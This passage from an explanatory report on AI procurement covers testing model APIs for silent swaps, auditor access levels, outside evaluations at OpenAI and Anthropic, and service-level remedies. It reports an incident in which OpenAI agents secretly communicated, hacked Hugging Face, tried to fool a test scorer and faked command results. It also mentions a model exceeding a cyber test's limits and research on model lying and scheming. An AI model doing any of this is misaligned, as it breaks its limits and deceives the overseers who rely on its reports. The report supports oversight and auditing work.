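Test results may also not carry over from one host to another. Azure filters content by default in ways that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model may refuse more often on Azure. Some hosts quantize models, storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money, which can change the answers. Only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

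Of the six developers counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere mentions it expressly in its terms. The other five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have competing-use clauses that might extend to it.

Replicate labels each version of a model with a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing a single bit of the files changes the code. Old versions stay available under their codes, so a tester can call the same one months later. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take this as proof that a supplier can tie a name permanently to one model. A closed developer could also publish hashes, since nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from its hash. But the customer would still have to trust the supplier to run the hashed files, so the contract should make it a breach to run anything else.

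Abraham and Bucknall scored what companies publish, and they do not infer misconduct from a low score. A developer with a low score may still keep excellent internal records of which version it tested and when it changed a filter. If it does, it can give a customer this information under a contract with little extra work.

### Detecting a swapped model

A customer can also look for evidence of substitution in the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which the customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model. The customer then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. The test statistic is the average match within the reference sample, plus the average match within the API sample, minus twice the average match between the two. It should be close to zero if both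 samples come from the same model. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantization, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It always detected a switch to a model from another family, but detected a switch between closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time.

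In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular supplier, across four Llama models and nine suppliers. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine suppliers, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this connection in the paper and state that no supplier saw the results before publication.

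A different model is not necessarily worse. On a coding test, the size of the statistical difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. A customer who wants money back would therefore need to show separately that the answers got worse.

The customer of a closed model has no reference copy, so it can only compare today's answers with those it saved earlier. That comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show whether the original was the model the supplier advertised.

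Later studies found the test less reliable in some settings. In experiments on smaller models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it usually detected quantization only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Running the same model on different software could also produce false results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of "shadow APIs" whose providers make deceptive claims about which model they serve, measured a miss rate of 18.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4.7% for the test. In the same study, LLMmap, a tool that tries to identify a model from its answers, had lower rates of 5% and 3%.

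Newer methods are even better at detecting complete swaps. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by asking it questions near the limits of its knowledge. Among 16 models, it caught all 155 economically relevant swaps, for no more than $0.24 per audit. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials, but by the arithmetic above, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. A later run of 28 trials, also without false alarms, lowers that bound to about 10%.

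A dishonest supplier could swap models for only some requests, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats as the main way a supplier would try to evade an audit. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the hardest replacement to detect was the previous release of the same model. When it handled 10% of requests, a test with 200 requests detected it in 33% or 69% of trials, depending on the prompts. With 400 requests, these rates rose to 62% and 93%. But with long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studied swaps partway through a conversation. After eight turns, its method caught about 35% of conversations in which each later turn had a 25% chance of coming from another model, and nearly 80% when that chance was 50%.

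Suppliers also change models by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse, and nobody detected the problem for weeks, though at its peak it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer would have to monitor the model continuously to catch a problem like this early, so the cost of each check matters.

Log probabilities make monitoring very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the log probabilities for one token of its reply. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers batch requests from different customers, so the test compares averages. On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, its AUC (the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one) was 0.915,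 compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.5 for random guessing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The researchers also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several suppliers, including nine across 14 endpoints at Fireworks AI. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

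*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice is. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between the model's scores for them and T is the temperature. If two scores are tied and an update moves one of them by 0.01, the ratio at a temperature of 1 goes from 1 to 1.01, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 1 to about 22,000, and one of the two tokens practically disappears from the answers.

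To find such prompts, the researchers send each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep the ones whose replies differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs they tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the model's output, but the API must let the customer set a low temperature.

Frequent checks produce many false alarms unless the customer sets a strict threshold. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a customer who tests every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year. A sensible customer would run a larger test to confirm an alarm before complaining to the supplier.

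### When more questions can replace deeper access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, number of queries and depth of access to the audited model. The deepest access included the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

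Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A bank, for example, might want to know whether its chatbot refuses more requests from people who write in Spanish. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. For all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough outputs can estimate the gap from them alone.

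When the developer cheated, more queries helped only if the probes had access to more than the model's prediction. In this task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking equally confident. Probes given only the prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, however many queries they used. On average, the AUC rose by 0.08 with access to the model's raw score, by a further 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first. With this extra access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

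Output tests can detect a swapped model but not a swapped response because a substitution test has a reference sample for comparison, while Goyal and colleagues' probes were applied to unfamiliar models. A customer who saved answers from a trusted period has such a sample, and so is in a better position than Goyal and colleagues were.

The third task was to tell when a language model was lying. The researchers used four real models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the average AUC was 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts did slightly better, at 0.92, and one with that access and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could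 make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

These probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lies. With full access and all the data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. For two of the models, it was close to 0.5, the level of chance, on lies where the model chose a different answer under pressure. Training on more transcripts often lowered the AUC on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind. An auditor with deep access could report excellent results on a test set and still miss the lies that matter to a bank.

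The numbers are a poor guide to what auditing a frontier model would take. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons. The charts also overstate the probes' performance, because they show the best of 64 runs, picked by their results on the test data. On the other hand, a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources. The general pattern is more useful. A customer who cares about accuracy or equal treatment should bargain for more queries first, while one who suspects the supplier of doctoring answers needs either a trusted reference or access to internals.

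### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary for specifying access. It distinguishes access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and combines these into three levels. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and exposes part of the model's workings, such as log probabilities.

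| | AL1, black-box | AL2, grey-box | AL3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, option to switch off filters | Adds log probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens | Adds full access to activations and filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safety measures | Adds internal test methods and deployment settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
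| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Releases that depend on the results |

The levels are for outside experts who look for dangerous capabilities. The authors match them to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

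An ordinary API customer gets less access than AL1 provides, because the developer doesn't offer it a version without safety training or let it read the system prompt. A bank doesn't need a version without safety training, but it could use log probabilities, which only become available at AL2. Customers should therefore ask for individual items rather than a level, and the authors accept that a developer may give more access in one respect than in another.

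Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find by asking questions, even for an evaluator with plenty of information. But they suggest that log probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation. This is broadly consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that the value of deeper access depended on what the auditor was looking for.

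### What to put in the testing clause

The figures below are examples for a chatbot of the bank's kind.

| Term | What the clause could require |
|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | The developer serves one named version and does not alter its weights, precision, filters or system prompt |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new version, with the old one still available for comparison |
| Log probabilities | The five likeliest tokens for one-token replies, and permission to set a low temperature |
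| Query allowance | 10,000 test requests a month, which the developer does not treat as a sign of abuse |
| Logs | The snapshot, settings and filters behind each request, kept for 12 months |
| Confidential test set | No training on the customer's test questions, no tuning to them and no retention after the test |

A developer could reasonably object to a complete freeze, because it will want to update its filters the same day a new jailbreak spreads. The clause can allow urgent safety changes as long as the developer reports them promptly and the customer can then repeat its tests.

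The overlap period matters because people may have to grade the answers. Grading 680 answers at two minutes each takes about 23 hours, which the firm could barely fit into OpenAI's five-day window for leaving.

To avoid arguments over which changes are "material", a contract could borrow three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose for regulators:

- If the model's capabilities or refusals change by more than a set amount, the supplier evaluates it again.
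- If its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift too far, the supplier updates its documentation.
- If the supplier changes a component, such as a filter, the system prompt or the routing of requests, it records and discloses the change.

The component trigger is the easiest to write into a contract because it requires no measurement. The parties would have to negotiate thresholds for the other two. A supplier might also learn to do well on the fixed prompts while the model changes elsewhere, so the customer should periodically replace some of the prompts.

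Customers may have trouble getting log probabilities, despite their low cost, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, which developers treat as a trade secret. A developer might accept a narrow contract term that covers one-token replies on a single account and forbids attempts to extract the model.

The query allowance costs very little. Ten thousand 500-token questions with 200-token answers would cost $39 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Grading the answers by hand would take more than 300 hours. The firm's main difficulty is likely to be the developer's rate limits and abuse detection, so the clause should address both.

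Logs are most valuable after something has gone wrong. If a fault affects 16% of requests, the bank will want to know which account holders got a bad answer, and it can't tell from the answers alone. An API response may include a model name, but that name is only the supplier's claim, and the response doesn't show which filters or settings were active. The contract should let an auditor compare a sample of the logs with the supplier's deployment records.

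The customer's test questions need protection because a developer that has seen them could train on them, even by accident, and the model would then do better on the test than in real use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers offer to retain no data, but that outsiders may have no way to verify this. They also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer could recognize a test more easily, since it usually knows which account an evaluator is using.

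This creates a problem for the software firm, which needs to tell the developer about its jailbreak tests to avoid suspension. But it doesn't need to announce ordinary accuracy tests, and can mix those questions into the chatbot's normal traffic, where the developer can't easily tell them apart. It should also save some questions for use only in a dispute.

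## On what terms have developers let outside evaluators in?

Safety evaluators have obtained access that ordinary API customers do not get, including unreleased models, internal source code and models with weakened safeguards. Their agreements are therefore good evidence of what a developer will sign. But evaluators usually give the developer considerable control over publication in return, and they sign with the developer, not with the customers who might rely on their findings.

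Two non-governmental groups and two government bodies do much of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, tests what AI models can do and investigates cases of misbehaviour. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. The government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI named all four among its outside testers, using the government bodies' earlier names, in a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

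### Contracts for tests before release

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators who test models before release. The evaluator, called the "Supplier", may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's terms.

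A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not released that particular version or snapshot by the date the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator tests a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) in March and OpenAI releases a later one in April, the March checkpoint is still unreleased. The evaluator cannot quote its answers without permission, even though customers are already using its successor. Under another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, most confidentiality ends after two years, which is too late to help anyone choose a model.

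Evaluators often work on such copies. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its engagements, describes a "near-final checkpoint" of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex that was representative of the model. Apollo also examined a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to provide a formal assessment. A customer who knew only that Apollo had examined the model might wrongly assume that the model had passed.

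By default, OpenAI gives evaluators the models it intends to release, and it grants deeper access when a safety question requires it. For GPT-5, it gave testers of cyber and biological risks versions with and without safeguards, and it let several other evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. For gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its own tests instead of repeating them. The reviewers saw results and methods over several weeks, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. A bank could ask for a similar review, which requires less computing power than running the tests.

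OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or API credits, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some evaluators decline the money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

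Less is public about the terms on which the government institutes work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which both have tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and the security of its products. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and later attacked the released version that customers were using. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time, and CAISI's work led to fixes.

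But CAISI focuses largely on national-security risks (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The Trump administration has also told technology firms that it will not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. A developer could truthfully tell a bank that the government had reviewed its model, but the bank could not look up what the review involved.

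### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues list the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR's own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), confirms all of this and is more informative than the list suggests.

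Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but it invited the three back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask OpenAI for datasets but could not search its systems themselves.

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts of individual agents' work, which it had selected and which left out most of the relevant activity. To check how much was missing, the investigators later drew 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.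 For the third visit, it added about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple text search, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the set.

A customer could use the same check on logs that a supplier has selected. If the bank keeps its own record of the chatbot's answers, it can draw a random sample and see whether the supplier's logs include those answers. This takes little work and doesn't rely on the supplier's assurance that the logs are complete.

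The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they collaborated and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A customer would probably care most about the last two, because they affect whether the behaviour could recur.

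The investigators were not allowed to query the main model, so they could not test whether changing an instruction would change the agents' behavior. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators had to infer motives from what the agents had written at the time. OpenAI gave them the agents' raw chains of thought, which helped a great deal.

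METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators needed this access to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

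OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the raw reasoning to 30 snippets, although the private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity, but believed the true figure was about 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons as intellectual property, so readers can check the lower figure only indirectly, against the results of the message tracing.

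The investigators had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it in the text. They wrote that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI also gave feedback on more than confidentiality, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

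The investigators still established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had also faked some recorded results of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These findings rest mainly on records, which OpenAI's staff could not easily have shaped in an interview. The investigators had only OpenAI's word for some other claims, such as that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

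METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The access became much better between July and August, but only because OpenAI chose to improve it. A customer negotiating for a right to investigate incidents should ask in advance for a test of whether the data are complete and a second visit if they are not.

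### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, the two companies promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow release decisions, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

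Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own funding. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

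More than 100 researchers signed a letter that day setting out minimum conditions for independence, The Straits Times reported. Under those conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant commercial business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it earns significant fees from Anthropic, or from selling Anthropic's models to its clients, it will struggle to meet the second condition. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to work with other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Working with several developers would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but would also give it more reason to stay on good terms with them all.

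The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, reported that both companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as October 5. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

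Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

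That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 contract excerpts, which require written approval before any publication. It also doesn't fit a pilot that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted and kept the devices it lent them on its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expected more transparency in future.

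On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
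|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; rules on what they may publish from conversations with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
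| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most useful for anyone drafting a contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to attest. A bank with the same right could report to its regulator that the developer had declined to confirm a particular fact, which might make the developer reconsider.

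Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

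Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) These grounds are broad enough to cover most refusals, but a contract could narrow them by requiring a written reason for each one.

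Employees may also be afraid to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi worries that others will now be more cautious. One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more.

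### Why developers hold back, and what would reassure them

Developers have secrets to protect. An evaluator who has read a company's training code could share what he learned with a rival or go to work for one. The Indian Express reports that the companies have discussed having their employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But an outsider may need information that a company regards as intellectual property in order to judge a risk. For example, a rival could learn something about how OpenAI trains its models from an agent's computing budget, but the budget also helps explain how the agent could keep up an attack for days.

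Tests can also be dangerous. To measure a model's capabilities, evaluators may need a version with lowered safeguards, which is also the version criminals would most want to steal. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Having more copies of such models in more places would create more chances for such incidents, so a developer can reasonably insist that the riskiest tests take place on systems it has approved.

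These are good reasons to restrict where evaluators work, what they take away and which details they publish, but much weaker reasons to let a developer edit their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests methods that other industries already use, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize or analyse information too sensitive for the developer to share directly. That could work well for a narrow question, but somebody would need to check the summaries, as the Hugging Face investigators' trouble with their AI assistants shows.

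The evaluator needs secrecy too, as Bucknall and colleagues argue, so that the developer cannot prepare for the tests. Present arrangements mostly protect the developer. The Hugging Face investigators wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises and waited for OpenAI to send it to them. This matters little when the evidence is a fixed set of old transcripts, but would matter a great deal if the evaluators were designing tests for OpenAI's next model.

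### How much confidence an audit justifies

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as the rigorous verification, by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information, of developers' claims about safety and security. It also includes judging the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. (They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3.)

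| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly findings about a particular system, with heavier reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice; the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
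| AAL-3 | Broader assessment of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company that has passed an AAL-1 audit could therefore still have deceived its auditor. The Hugging Face investigation seems to fall around this level. The investigators checked the completeness of their data more carefully than one might expect at AAL-1, but they studied only one incident and could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or management.

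The proposal would also limit how long a customer can rely on an audit, since a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If an auditor approved a model with a particular safety filter, for example, the finding would lapse when the developer removed it. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms that prevent a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Many of the more than 40 co-authors work for organisations that audit AI systems or would like to, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if the proposal is adopted. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary, but a buyer has reason to be a little wary of how much auditing the proposal recommends.

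### Can a paying customer rely on these reviews?

The developer usually gets the full report, while the customer sees only what the developer and evaluator agree to publish. OpenAI received 61 pages on the monitoring system well before the public got a summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Even under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the unredacted report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while outsiders might see a summary or a redacted version.

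The evaluator probably owes the customer no enforceable duty. It has no contract with the bank, and under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts it is a supplier of services to OpenAI. The bank could try to sue in negligence if it had relied on a careless report, but courts have been reluctant to hold auditors liable to everyone who reads their work. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had bought its shares in reliance on the accounts. American law varies between states. An evaluator that publishes a free public report with a long list of limitations would be even harder to sue successfully.

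A buyer or lender in a corporate transaction sometimes avoids this problem with a reliance letter, in which the author of a report accepts responsibility to a named reader, usually up to a fixed sum. A bank could ask an AI evaluator for one. A consulting firm such as Accenture might agree for a fee, if its contract with the developer allowed it, but a small non-profit that takes no money from developers has little reason to accept the risk.

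The customer would usually find it easier to get promises from the developer, which has the full report and knows what it has redacted. The developer could promise that the published summary fairly describes the findings and that it will tell the customer when a later change undermines a conclusion. It could also promise that the evaluator tested the snapshot the developer is selling, or explain how the two differ. The customer could also ask to read the full report on the developer's premises, under restrictions like those OpenAI imposed on METR. A developer that refuses even this may have good security reasons, but the customer should then give the review no more weight than any other public statement by the company.

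## What can a customer claim when a model fails?

Under standard terms, a customer can usually get a small credit if a cloud platform's model is unreachable, but often has no claim if the model gives wrong answers. To get more, the customer needs a contract that sets a standard for the model and states what happens if the model doesn't meet it.

### Correction, credits and refunds

Suppose an update makes the bank's chatbot misquote fees. The software firm would first ask the developer to fix the fault, and would need to give engineers a way to reproduce it, such as the same questions with last month's answers and today's. But the firm has no right to a fix. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not guarantee "that defects will be corrected", and Anthropic provides its services "as is" and "as available". Developers repair large outages quickly anyway because thousands of customers complain at once,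 but they can more easily ignore a fault in one bank's fee questions. The firm might do better to ask for the previous snapshot, since the developer can restore it without finding the cause.

Credits are the standard remedy for outages on the cloud platforms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) and Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* set these credits as a share of the customer's monthly bill for the service.

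| Uptime in the month | Bedrock | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% to just under 99.9% | 10% | None |
| 99% to just under 99.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% to just under 99% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 95% | 100% | 50% |

In a 30-day month, uptime falls below 99.9% after about 43 minutes of complete outage, below 99.5% after 3.6 hours and below 95% after 36 hours. Google promises just 95% uptime for some Gemini models that it plans to offer only briefly.

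The customer has to claim the credit and prove the outage from its own logs. Google Cloud allows 30 days to file a claim, and AWS allows until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. A claim to AWS must state the availability for every affected five-minute interval, and AWS treats an interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available. A firm that switches to a backup model during an outage therefore weakens its claim, unless it keeps sending a few test requests to Bedrock.

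Both companies measure uptime by error codes, so a wrong answer counts as a success. The bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 would hardly have affected uptime measured this way. AWS also gives no credit for failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", although many customers would expect the credits to cover them. Google promises some customers who reserve capacity a minimum speed, such as 60 tokens a second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not a minimum level of accuracy.

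A stated uptime target may give a customer even less to claim. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) says the new tier "targets" 99.5% uptime, and a customer would need to check whether it is owed anything if AWS misses that target. The main terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no outage credits.

Refunds are even rarer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and ConductAtlas quotes the same line from the January 2026 version. The only refund the 2025 agreement expressly provides is for unused prepaid services if OpenAI ends the contract because of an infringement claim. Anthropic's commercial terms provide no refund for poor performance.

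### Damages and indemnities

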